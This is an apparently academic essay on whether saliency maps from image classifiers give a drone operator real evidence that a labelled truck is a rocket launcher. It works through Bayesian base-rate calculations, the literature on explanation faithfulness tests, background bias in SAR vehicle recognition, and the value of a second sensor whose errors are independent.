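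Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, which they did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that mattered to a model raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by about 7, and the margins of error overlap. So some of the benefit may have come from reading more carefully, whatever the highlights marked. In a second experiment, on whether product reviews were favourable, none of the explanations helped noticeably. Both tasks used text, so the effect sizes may not carry over to drone imagery.

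The other way a map could help is by showing how the model arrived at its label, since an operator cannot see inside the model. User studies suggest that maps are more useful for this. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps and separated tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer or detecting its biases, from tasks about the image, such as classifying it with the AI's help. Maps helped less often with tasks about the image, and usually only when the AI was right. In tasks about the AI, they usually helped when it was wrong. An operator deciding whether the truck is a launcher is doing a task about the image, and most needs help when the label is false.

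### Evidence about the truck and evidence about the model

A saliency map is evidence about the model, as is a record of how often the model mistakes pipe carriers for launchers. Both bear on whether the truck is a launcher only because the operator is relying on the model's label. A sharper photograph of the tubes would be evidence about the truck itself.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model trained on images in which a small marker in one corner goes along with the correct label. The model labels 98% of marked test images correctly, but only 63% of unmarked ones. The peak of the Grad-CAM map falls within the marker's five-by-five-pixel area in all the marked images, and in 92% of the unmarked images, where that area is empty. The empty corner holds no information about the object in the picture, but the highlight there exposes the model's dependence on the marker.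 A simpler derivative map peaked there in only 56% of the unmarked images, so the choice of method and its measured faithfulness both matter. A map also gives only a partial account of the model. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) uses the data processing inequality to argue that any explanation much simpler than a model must misrepresent some of what the model does.

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock explains how evidence about a source bears on what the source reports. In his example, an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white. Simon, whom the listener regards as very reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent. This gives the listener a reason to stop relying on Herbert, but not to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. Pollock calls Simon's warning an undercutting defeater.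 A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives an example closer to the case of a sensor, taken from Pollock's predecessor Roderick Chisholm. If all the light in a room is red, an object's red appearance no longer shows that it is red.

Drone footage of the truck's crew lowering a tube into a trench and joining it to a water main would rebut the "launcher" label. A saliency map that highlights the road instead of the truck undercuts the label by giving the operator less reason to rely on it, but the truck may still be a launcher.

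An operator who loses the only reason for an identification should return to the probability that applied before the label appeared. If one truck in ten in the area is a launcher, that probability is 10%. Unless the truck's appearance or surroundings supply another reason, the operator no longer has the information indicating a military objective that the US Defense Department's manual has required since 2023.

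### The calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that one truck in ten is a launcher, and that the model puts the label "rocket launcher" on 90% of launchers and 5% of other trucks. Among 2,000 trucks, it would correctly label 180 of the 200 launchers and wrongly label 90 of the 1,800 other trucks. So 180 of the 270 labelled trucks, or 67%, would be launchers. This calculation ignores the truck's score of 0.92 and uses only the presence of the label.

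Now suppose the map is on-object for 95% of the correct alarms and 90% of the false ones. On-object maps then cover 171 launchers and 81 other trucks, so an alarm with an on-object map has a 68% probability (171 out of 252) of being a launcher. Off-object maps cover 9 launchers and 9 other trucks, so the probability for those alarms is 50%.

The same result follows from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by this ratio:

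$$\frac{P(\text{launcher}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{launcher})}{P(\text{other})}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{launcher})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{other})}$$

Before the label, the odds of a launcher are 1 to 9. The label has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18, which raises the odds to 2 to 1. An on-object map then adds little, because its ratio is only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. An off-object map has a ratio of 0.05/0.10, which halves the odds to 1 to 1. The probability is still well above the initial 10%, because the label and the off-object map together have a ratio of 9.

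An operator who believes that an on-object map is five times as likely for a real launcher as for a false alarm will multiply the odds of 2 to 1 by 5 and get 10 to 1, or 91%. In the earlier example, where destroying the launcher is worth only a quarter of the harm of a mistake, the inequality that Schmitt and Schauss propose requires a probability above 80%. The operator would believe that the truck passes this threshold and might attack, when the correct probability is 68%. Among the 252 trucks with on-object maps, the operator would expect about 23 not to be launchers, but there are 81.

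Even if the map were on-object for every correct alarm, it could not justify the operator's figure. It would still be on-object for 90% of false alarms, so the ratio would be 1/0.90, or 1.11, and the probability would reach only 69%. The limit comes from the false alarms, because a feature that 90% of them share cannot rule out many of them. An off-object map has no such limit, because the rarer it is among correct alarms, the more strongly it counts against the label.

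Computing maps doesn't change how many of the 270 labelled trucks are launchers, so the probabilities after the maps must still average 67% across all the trucks. Since 252 of the maps are on-object, an on-object map can raise the probability by only about one percentage point, while each of the other 18 lowers it by 17.

The base rate matters far more than either map. If only one truck in a hundred were a launcher, a truck labeled a launcher would have a 15% probability of being one. An on-object map would raise that probability to 16%, and an off-object map would lower it to 8%.

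An on-object map should sometimes make the operator less sure. Suppose the operator, looking at the truck unaided, also judges it a launcher, and makes this judgement four times as often for launchers as for other trucks. If the operator and the model made their errors independently, the odds that the truck is a launcher would rise from 2 to 1 (67%) to 8 to 1 (89%). If both relied entirely on the tubes and went wrong on the same trucks, the operator's judgement would add nothing, and the probability would stay at 67%. *Tell Me Why* (2025) models this situation with experts who give their opinions in turn. When they also give reasons, a listener can separate what is new in each opinion from what earlier experts have already contributed. A map that marks the tubes provides such a reason, so an operator who also relied on the tubes should move from 89% back towards 67%.

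### Why false alarms have convincing maps

The 90% rate for false alarms is invented, but a high rate is plausible because a model that mistakes any row of tubes for a launcher produces the same map for a pipe carrier as for a real launcher.

Published examples show the same pattern. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), a network misclassifies a tiger shark as a hammerhead, and the map highlights the shark's tail. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a network that must name the colour of an object in a simple scene seems to pick out the right object, a small red ball, but gives the colour as brown. *Poly-CAM* (2022) uses maps to mask misclassified photographs so that only the highlighted parts remain visible. A viewer can then make out the strawberry that the network wrongly reported, or the typical features of a chainsaw. This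 helps a developer who knows that the label is wrong, but an operator who doesn't know might take the features as confirmation.

Maps for different labels can also look alike. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a picture of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are essentially the same. Such maps tend to highlight edges, which are the same whatever the label. Rudin objects to showing maps only for the correct label, because this hides the similarity. A display that shows the operator only the map for "rocket launcher" can hide it too. If the operator also saw the map for "cargo truck", and it marked the same tubes, they would see that the highlight does not favour either label.

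The X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues measured how often convincing maps accompany errors. They trained two networks on images from one American hospital and tested them there, at a second American hospital and in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions for each network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false. For each map, they divided the share of the highlighting that fell within the chest by the share of the picture that the chest occupied, so evenly spread highlighting would give 1. With the older type of network, a convolutional one, the typical value was about 1.6 for both correct and false findings, and fewer than 3% of findings had a value below 1.

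Their explanation is that a confident false finding results from strong apparent evidence, which lies in the chest just as real evidence does. The comparison with the truck is imperfect because the chest fills much of an X-ray, while a truck is a small part of a drone image. A highlight can fall within the chest and still miss the diseased spot, so a measure confined to the spot might have separated correct from false findings better.

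For some false alarms, the saliency map highlights areas outside the object. Petsiuk and colleagues show a television that a detector labelled a microwave because of its surroundings. *TrustNet*, a paper on software that detects strokes in brain scans, reports that the maps for false alarms highlighted unimportant regions, but it bases this on six images. These cases show that such a map can expose an error, but not how often this happens.

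### What rates would reverse the result

The asymmetry depends on the rates, and other rates could reverse it. Let $a$ be the share of correct alarms with on-object maps and $b$ the share of false alarms with them. If $a$ is larger than $b$, an on-object map multiplies the odds by $a/b$, and an off-object map divides them by $(1-b)/(1-a)$. The on-object map has the stronger effect when

$$\frac{a}{b}>\frac{1-b}{1-a},\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad a+b<1$$

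If $a$ is 95%, $b$ would have to be below 5%. The table gives the results for several invented pairs of rates, all starting from 67%.

| On-object among correct alarms | On-object among false alarms | Probability after an on-object map | Probability after an off-object map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 68% | 50% |
| 95% | 19% | 91% | 11% |
| 60% | 10% | 92% | 47% |
| 90% | 95% | 65% | 80% |

The overconfident operator unknowingly assumes that only about one false alarm in five has its highlight on the truck, as the second row shows. Even under that assumption, a highlight off the truck is stronger evidence than a highlight on it.

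The result reverses in the third row. Such rates might arise if the operator counted only highlights on a part that launchers have and pipe carriers lack, such as the turntable under the tubes. The model would have to rely on that part often, and the map would have to be fine enough to separate it from the tubes. A grid of 16-pixel cells is too coarse for that. Where the turntable is visible, the operator could also examine it directly.

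In the last row, on-object maps are more common among false alarms, so a highlight on the truck should lower the operator's confidence. Chapagai and colleagues found something similar at the hospital where the convolutional network had been trained. Keeping only the half of its findings with the most chest-centred maps slightly raised the share that were false, from 63.6% to 64.8%. In Hanoi, the same selection lowered that share from 56.6% to 50.3%, but keeping the half about which the network was most confident lowered it further, to 42.1%.

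Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the change to a different mix of findings at each hospital. A force that moves to a new region also meets a different mix of trucks, so rates measured in the old region may be wrong there. The researchers fitted a rule for spotting errors at the first hospital, where a chest-centred map was a weak sign of error. In Hanoi, that rule did worse than the same rule without maps. Refitting it with local cases removed this disadvantage but brought no clear gain for findings that the network had reported. It did help at some sites with diseases that the network had missed, so maps may be more useful for looking for overlooked launchers than for confirming reported ones.

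### Whether an explanation can be evidence

An operator may object that these ratios leave something out. If the truck is a launcher, that would explain why the tubes lit up, and a good explanation seems to count for something in itself. Philosophers of science have debated the general question. Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, consider a hypothesis $H$, an observation $O$ and the further proposition $E$ that $H$ would explain $O$ if both were true. They argue that

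$$\Pr(H\mid O\,\&\,E)=\Pr(H\mid O)$$

On this view, once an operator has given the highlight its proper weight, the fact that a launcher would explain it adds no further evidence, because a load of pipes would explain it too.

McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, reply that an explanation can matter without raising a probability, by making it more resilient, or less likely to change with new evidence. For example, two operators might both put the truck at 67%, but only one has a faithful map showing that the label depended on the tubes. If they then learn that the road surface in the area distorts thermal images, the operator with the map has less reason to change the estimate, because the road played little part in the label. If they learn instead that a pipeline is under construction nearby, the map gives no such reason to keep the estimate, because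 the tubes could be pipes. Roche and Sober dispute this reply.

The reply that best fits saliency maps is Climenhaga's *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, which argues that the equation fails in the cases Roche and Sober concentrate on, those involving frequency data. In such cases, an observation raises the probability of a hypothesis only if there is an explanatory connection between the two. *Confirmation by Explanation* (Tešić, Eva and Hartmann, 2017) also sets out conditions under which explanatory considerations can give a hypothesis substantial support. For the truck, the connection would be that the label appeared because the truck is a launcher. If the label appeared because of the road, that connection is missing and the label is no reason to believe the truck is a launcher. A saliency map bears on which of these happened, so it can be evidence about the truck through the label.

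However, the connection between being a launcher and getting the label has two links: launchers have those tubes, and the tubes lead to the label. A map that highlights the object supports the second link, which the operator had probably taken for granted. The first link is doubtful because pipe carriers also have tubes.

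## Whether the highlight shows what the model relied on

When a model labels a truck "rocket launcher", an operator can learn something about the truck from a saliency map only through that label, and only if the map is faithful to the model. Whether the map is faithful is separate from whether it looks right, so there are four possible cases.

| | The highlight is on the tubes and looks right | The highlight is on the road and looks wrong |
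|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | The model relied on the tubes | The model relied on the road |
| Unfaithful map | The model relied on the road | The model relied on the tubes |

The operator can see what the map highlights but not what the model relied on. Two maps may highlight the same tubes, pixel for pixel, even though the model based one label on that cargo and the other on the road surface. Studying the map more closely doesn't reveal the difference, so researchers have devised tests of faithfulness, which measure whether a map shows what the model relied on. More recently, they have begun to evaluate the tests themselves.

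### A highlight on the tubes when the model relied on the road

Long, straight, warm tubes stand out in a thermal image whether or not the model relies on them, and some saliency methods copy such outlines from the image into the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any model or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output.

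"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image, and recomputes the map at each stage. If the map depends on what the network has learned, it should stop resembling the original. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains another network on them. That network can memorise the shuffled labels but does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

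Grad-CAM and the plain derivative map passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the derivative map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random, so it cannot help anyone find a fault in the model. Integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. For a picture of a small bird, the map still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and a person judging by eye would have accepted it. However, its signed values had lost all correlation with the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

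Passing shows only that a map depends on the model in some way. Failing may also mean less than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too.

A more direct test is to remove what the map marks and measure how the model's score changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised this in their article on RISE, using two curves called deletion and insertion. Deletion gradually covers the image, beginning with the regions the map ranks highest. If the map is faithful, the score drops early and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the regions in the same order, so a faithful map gives a large area.

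Suppose a close crop of the truck has four regions of equal size, and the model's score of 0.92 comes mostly from the road. One saliency map ranks the tubes first, then the cab, the field and the road. Another ranks the road first, then the field, the tubes and the cab.

| Regions covered | Score, tubes ranked first | Score, road ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
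| 2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With $s_k$ for the score after $k$ regions, the area under the deletion curve is

$$A=\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{s_0+s_4}{2}+s_1+s_2+s_3\right)$$

This comes to 0.69 for the map that favours the tubes and 0.26 for the one that favours the road. Covering the regions in random order would give 0.48 on average, so the tubes map, which is the convincing one, does worse than chance. If each region adds the same amount to the score whatever else is visible, the insertion areas are 0.27 for the tubes map and 0.70 for the other, so the convincing map again scores worse.

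A saliency map's appearance is a poor guide to its faithfulness. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (August 2026), Ahmed and Syfullah trained a small network to recognise hand signs and compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a later version that draws tighter highlights. Over 200 images, both methods clearly beat a random order, but the Grad-CAM++ maps were less faithful than the Grad-CAM maps. The deletion area, where lower is better, was 0.081 for Grad-CAM, 0.110 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.211 for the random order. The insertion areas, where higher is better, were 0.888, 0.774 and 0.605.

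When Ahmed and Syfullah masked each image with its own map, so that mainly the highlighted part remained, the network's confidence fell by an average of 54% with Grad-CAM and 97% with Grad-CAM++. Any smaller highlight would produce some of that gap, because it leaves less of the picture. The two curves do not have this weakness, because they rank every pixel. Ahmed and Syfullah attribute the gap to the network using the whole hand, while the tighter maps mark only the fingers. Similarly, a map that neatly outlines the tubes could leave out a chassis and some road that the model also used, and an operator would probably still prefer it to a blurrier map that was more accurate.

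### What the tests themselves get wrong

With deletion, as with every method that covers part of an image, the score may fall because the altered image differs from those the model was trained on rather than because the missing part mattered. Hooker and colleagues tried to remove this doubt in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their test, remove-and-retrain, deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the data set and trains a new network on what is left. Since the new network is trained on images with pixels missing, a fall in its accuracy should mean that the missing pixels held information. They trained five networks for each method and each share of pixels removed.

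Several methods did little better than a random ranking. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on a set of small photographs. When integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of SHAP chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. The pixels that Grad-CAM chose did matter.

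If the tubes and the stabilising jacks are each enough to identify a launcher, a network retrained on images without the tubes can learn from the jacks and stay accurate, even though the original model relied on the tubes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy might not fall until every redundant feature is removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels are a new clue, because a hole in the shape of a row of tubes still shows where the tubes were.

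The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test also favours blurred maps, and that ROAD, a later test designed to fill in the removed pixels more naturally, has the same bias. This fits a result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, where smoothing one method's maps raised their score to about the level of Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM maps are already smooth, so their good results may come partly from this bias.

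In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen showed that the result of the deletion test depends heavily on how pixels are removed. Their network sorted breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They ran the test on the same maps with several ways of removing a patch. When they painted patches black, the areas for all the methods lay between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order gave 0.355, so the maps appeared no better than chance. When they left the same patches out of the network's computation, which is possible in a type of network called a transformer, the random order gave 0.512 and Grad-CAM 0.336.

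Poolpol and colleagues attribute the first result to the black patches, whose value lay outside the range of the test scans. They also report that the ranking of the two best methods changed with the replacement, but the two methods' margins of error overlap. The change from worthless to informative is better supported, although it rests on 116 test scans and a network that was right only 57% of the time. A supplier who quotes a deletion score for its maps without saying what replaced the deleted areas, or how deletion in a random order scored, therefore tells a buyer very little.

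The MRI study also gives evidence on whether a map is specific to the label. Some methods mark what the network attends to in general, regardless of the label. To compare these fairly with Grad-CAM, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three labels. This raised its deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order, so much of what Grad-CAM captured was specific to the label. An operator who sees a general attention map under the words "rocket launcher" may mistake it for an explanation of that label.

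### What no map of a certain kind can show

All of these tests grade particular maps on particular models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a map could reveal in principle. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values always add up to the difference between the model's score for the image and its average score for a set of reference images, the baseline:

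$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the value that the method assigns to feature $j$, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the image and $\mu$ is the baseline. Linearity requires that, if a model's score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, the value assigned to a feature depends only on that feature's contribution. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, the method used in the Digital Shield prototype.

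A user of the map wants to know how the score would behave if one feature changed within some range around its present value, for instance whether it would rise or stay flat. The user has two hypotheses and picks one by looking at the map. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its values, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

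$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the map and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 on both, which is already the best that this inequality allows.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet both conditions.

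For example, suppose the only feature is the heat of the tubes, measured from 0 to 1, and that it is 0.5 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Model A's score rises from 0.35 at zero heat to 0.92 at a heat of 0.4, then stays level. Model B's score stays at 0.35 until a heat of 0.4, then rises steeply and linearly to 0.92 at 0.5. A complete method has to give the tubes $0.92-0.35=0.57$ in both models. If the tubes had been slightly cooler, at 0.45, model A would still have scored 0.92, but model B would have scored only about 0.64. The map therefore cannot show whether the label depended on a small difference in temperature.

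The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible models, and the methods might work better on models produced by training. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on almost every data set. On the three image data sets, so did every other method they tried, including the plain derivative, which the theorem does not cover. These experiments tested the methods on single pixels, and it may be easier to tell whether a model relied on the tubes as a whole.

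They identify two ways out. The derivative does answer questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger ones, the user can skip the map and run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. If the score cannot change faster than a rate $L$, and the user wants to detect any change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, then $n$ runs give a sensitivity of

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

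with no false alarms. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five runs are enough for 92% when only one feature is in question. For ten features that may act together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000. An operator's question about the truck is usually coarser, namely whether the label would survive without the tubes. A technician could answer it by covering the tubes in several different ways and rerunning the model, though the problem of what to put in the hole remains.

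According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies only on the fact that models of similar quality can rank such features differently. If tubes and a heavy chassis nearly always appear together in the training images, one model may learn to rely on the tubes and its successor on the chassis. After a software update, an operator could then see the highlight move from one part of the same truck to another, even though the truck had not changed and both maps were faithful.

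Small changes to an image can also alter its map while the label stays the same.

So a highlight on the tubes is strong evidence that the model relied on them only if the saliency method has performed well in tests on that model and that kind of imagery. Test results for breast scans or hand signs do not carry over to thermal images of vehicles.

### A highlight on the road when the model relied on the tubes

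An unfaithful map can also look wrong. This seems less dangerous, because an operator is unlikely to attack a truck when the map highlights a patch of gravel. The harm is instead that the operator discards a correct label.

A saliency map can highlight a feature that the model ignores. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that demonstrably ignored certain false cues, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. When they gave these models images containing the cue, the maps could wrongly suggest that the model relied on it.

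Errors of this kind make an off-object map weaker evidence of a false alarm. In the earlier calculation, such a map lowered the probability of a launcher from 67% to 50%. Suppose the method also randomly misplaces one in ten of the highlights that would have fallen on the truck. Off-object maps then accompany 14.5% of correct alarms instead of 5%, and 19% of false ones instead of 10%, so an off-object map lowers the probability only to 60%.

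The operator cannot tell from the picture alone whether the model relied on the road. Rerunning the model with the road covered would be more informative than looking at the picture again. If the score stays near 0.92, the road was probably not the reason for the label.

### A highlight on the background that is right about the model

The best-documented cases of models that rely on the wrong thing come from military radar. Synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud, builds an image from echoes gathered by a moving sensor. A vehicle appears as a bright cluster of echoes with a dark shadow behind it, where the beam does not reach. Echoes from the surrounding ground are called clutter. The standard public data set, MSTAR, dates from the late 1990s and contains ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer.

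In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues measured how much each part of the image mattered to a network that recognised these vehicles. They blacked out the target, the shadow and the clutter in every combination and recorded how often the network was still right.

| Parts left visible | Correct |
|---|---|
| Target, shadow and clutter | 98% |
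| Target and clutter | 65% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Target only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

On average, hiding the ground reduced the network's accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but the results varied widely by vehicle type. The network recognised the ZSU, an air defence vehicle, 99% of the time from the target alone. It recognised the BTR-70, an armoured carrier, 6% of the time from the target alone and 70% from the clutter alone. The ZIL truck reached 97% on clutter alone, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may simply have defaulted to "ZIL" when it was uncertain.

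They also made maps by sliding a small black square across aligned images of one vehicle type and recording how often the network was still right at each position. For several of the armoured vehicles, the turret mattered most, as a human analyst might expect. For the BTR-70 and the BRDM-2, a scout car, covering the vehicle reduced accuracy less than covering its surroundings. Those maps look wrong, but they show that the network was recognising the place instead of the vehicle.

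The black patches raise the same doubt as in the deletion test, because the network had never seen an image with its ground missing. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, avoided this problem by training networks on masked images from the start. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-pixel image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. A modern network still named the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 99.1% with the whole image and 98.5% with the vehicle alone.

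Part of the reason is that the ratio of target brightness to clutter brightness differs by vehicle type. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) lists this ratio for each type. It ranges from 9.3 decibels for the BTR-70 to 16.7 for the ZSU in the training images, and from 9.4 to 17.3 in the test images, with the vehicle types in almost the same order. A network could therefore use the brightness of the ground to narrow down the vehicle type, and this would improve its score on the standard test.

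Shaya's masked networks show that the background is enough to predict the label, but a network trained on whole images might not use it, because the vehicle is enough too. Testing on new scenes gives better evidence of whether it does. ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 civilian vehicle types, lets researchers train on two simple scenes and test on three cluttered ones. Shaya found that accuracy fell from 96.8% on the training scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. A network that was shown only the vehicles, with the ground blanked out, reached 30.8% on the new scenes, so the ground had been misleading the network trained on whole images.

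Shaya found that SARATR-X, a model that had already learned from about 180,000 radar images, relied more on the background than a network first trained on photographs, though radar training might be expected to help. With the vehicle removed from MSTAR images, SARATR-X had an accuracy of 79.2%, compared with 73.3% for the other network. The two had the same accuracy on whole MSTAR images, so the usual benchmark figure would not have shown the difference.

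Other researchers have divided the credit between vehicle and ground using the same rule as SHAP. In *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), the ground received more than 20% of the credit in every ordinary network, and less than 10% after a training method designed to discourage reliance on it. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) reports a share as high as 56% for one network, but calls the measure a rough estimate. The shares depend on the method and the data, but the ground also mattered in the masking experiments, which do not use this rule.

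Saliency maps helped reveal the problem. Shaya recounts that in 2018 Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. They could discover this only by accepting maps that looked wrong. In *C-RISE*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) adapted RISE to radar images and judged the result more interpretable because more of the highlight falls on the target. If a network relies on the ground, the less faithful map scores better by that standard. A force that chose its mapping method this way might never see a highlight on the road, even if its model often relied on roads.

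Suppose the launchers in the training set all stood on gravel at one test range, and the pipe carrier is now driving on gravel. A faithful map would highlight the road, giving the operator good reason to distrust the label. The problem is easier to spot because gravel is easy to see and obviously has nothing to do with whether a vehicle is a launcher.

Many false cues are harder to find with a saliency map. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues planted one of three cues in X-rays and in photographs of dogs, pairing each cue with one label. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a slight blur of the background. They counted a model as dependent on a cue if adding it to other images switched the label more than 85% of the time. When they knew the cue and made maps of images that contained it, the maps revealed the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. A developer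 who did not know the cue would mostly inspect images without it, and maps of those images did not conclusively distinguish a dependent model from a sound one. In a trial with 200 people, those who had not been told what to look for could not detect the dependence with any of the explanations offered.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, using a different measure, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. But an operator has only one map of one truck to judge from. If the training images of launchers came from a sensor with slightly softer focus, the cue would be spread over the whole picture, and the map could not highlight it in any one spot. If the cue is missing from the current image, the map may show nothing wrong, and the model may still fail on the next truck.

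### A faithful highlight on the tubes of a pipe truck

In the remaining case, the map correctly marks the tubes on the truck as what the model relied on, but the tubes are water pipes. Randomising the model's weights destroys the highlight, and covering the tubes lowers the score far more than covering the road does.

The sign-language network's errors followed this pattern. In each of the five misclassified images Ahmed and Syfullah examined, the maps for the wrong sign and the right sign fell on the same hand. The network had located the hand but confused two similar hand shapes. Its wrong answers also scored high, averaging 0.81 over all 40 errors in the test set and exceeding 0.99 in 11 of them. The map for the wrong sign tended to spread over more of the hand, but in the most common confusion the difference was too fine for the map's 14 by 14 grid. Ahmed and Syfullah recommend higher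 resolution rather than better attention.

The pipe carrier example also involves a missing label, and Shaya's radar experiments include a milder version of that problem. The network trained on 30 vehicle types at two viewing angles and on 10 others at only one. At the second angle, 45 degrees from the first, it recognised those 10 types 9% of the time and labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 types. It had recognised 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. The gap in the training data led the network to name the wrong vehicle, and a faithful saliency map of such an answer could only mark features the two vehicles shared.

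## Confirmation from a second sensor

If a model misidentifies pipes as launch tubes, even a faithful saliency map can't correct the error. A second source of information about the truck sometimes can, if it isn't subject to the same error. Two sources corroborate each other to the extent that their errors have different causes.

In the ideal case they fail independently. Let $F_1$ be the event that the first source takes some other truck for a launcher, and $F_2$ the event that the second does. Among trucks that are not launchers, independence means that

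$$P(F_1\cap F_2)=P(F_1)\cdot P(F_2)$$

so two sources that each fail once in a thousand cases would fail together once in a million. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, explain why this appeals to makers of automated cars. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases takes an enormous amount of test data, while showing that each of two subsystems fails less than once in a thousand takes far less. But the shortcut is only valid if the failures really are independent.

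### The calculation with a second sensor

The earlier calculation left 270 trucks labelled "rocket launcher", of which 180 (67%) were launchers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a second sensor confirms 80% of these launchers and wrongly confirms 5% of the other labelled trucks. It confirms 144 launchers and, on average, 4.5 other trucks, so a confirmed truck has a 97% probability of being a launcher. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into 32 to 1.

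Now suppose that the second sensor also mistakes half of the first sensor's false alarms for launchers. It still confirms 144 launchers, but it also confirms 45 of the 90 other trucks, so the probability that a confirmed truck is a launcher is only 76%. That would not be enough in the earlier example, where the law or the commander's own judgement required more than 80%. To exceed 80%, the second sensor would have to confirm fewer than 40% of the false alarms.

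Testing the second sensor alone would not show how many of its errors the model also makes. The original population included 1,800 trucks that were not launchers. If the sensor mistakes 90 of them for launchers, its error rate is 5%, whether the model had also mislabelled 45 of those 90 or only 4 or 5. A buyer has to test both sensors on the same trucks and count the errors they share.

Shared errors also make a disagreement between the sensors weaker evidence against the label. When the second sensor does not confirm the label, the probability that the object is a launcher drops to 30% if the sensors' errors are independent, but only to 44% if they share half their errors.

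### What different kinds of intelligence can show

Whether two sensors share an error depends on what caused it. Synthetic aperture radar could help a great deal if cloud blurred the thermal image, because radar penetrates cloud. It may help very little if the model responded to a row of long cylinders, since steel pipes and launch tubes are both metal cylinders and may return similar echoes.

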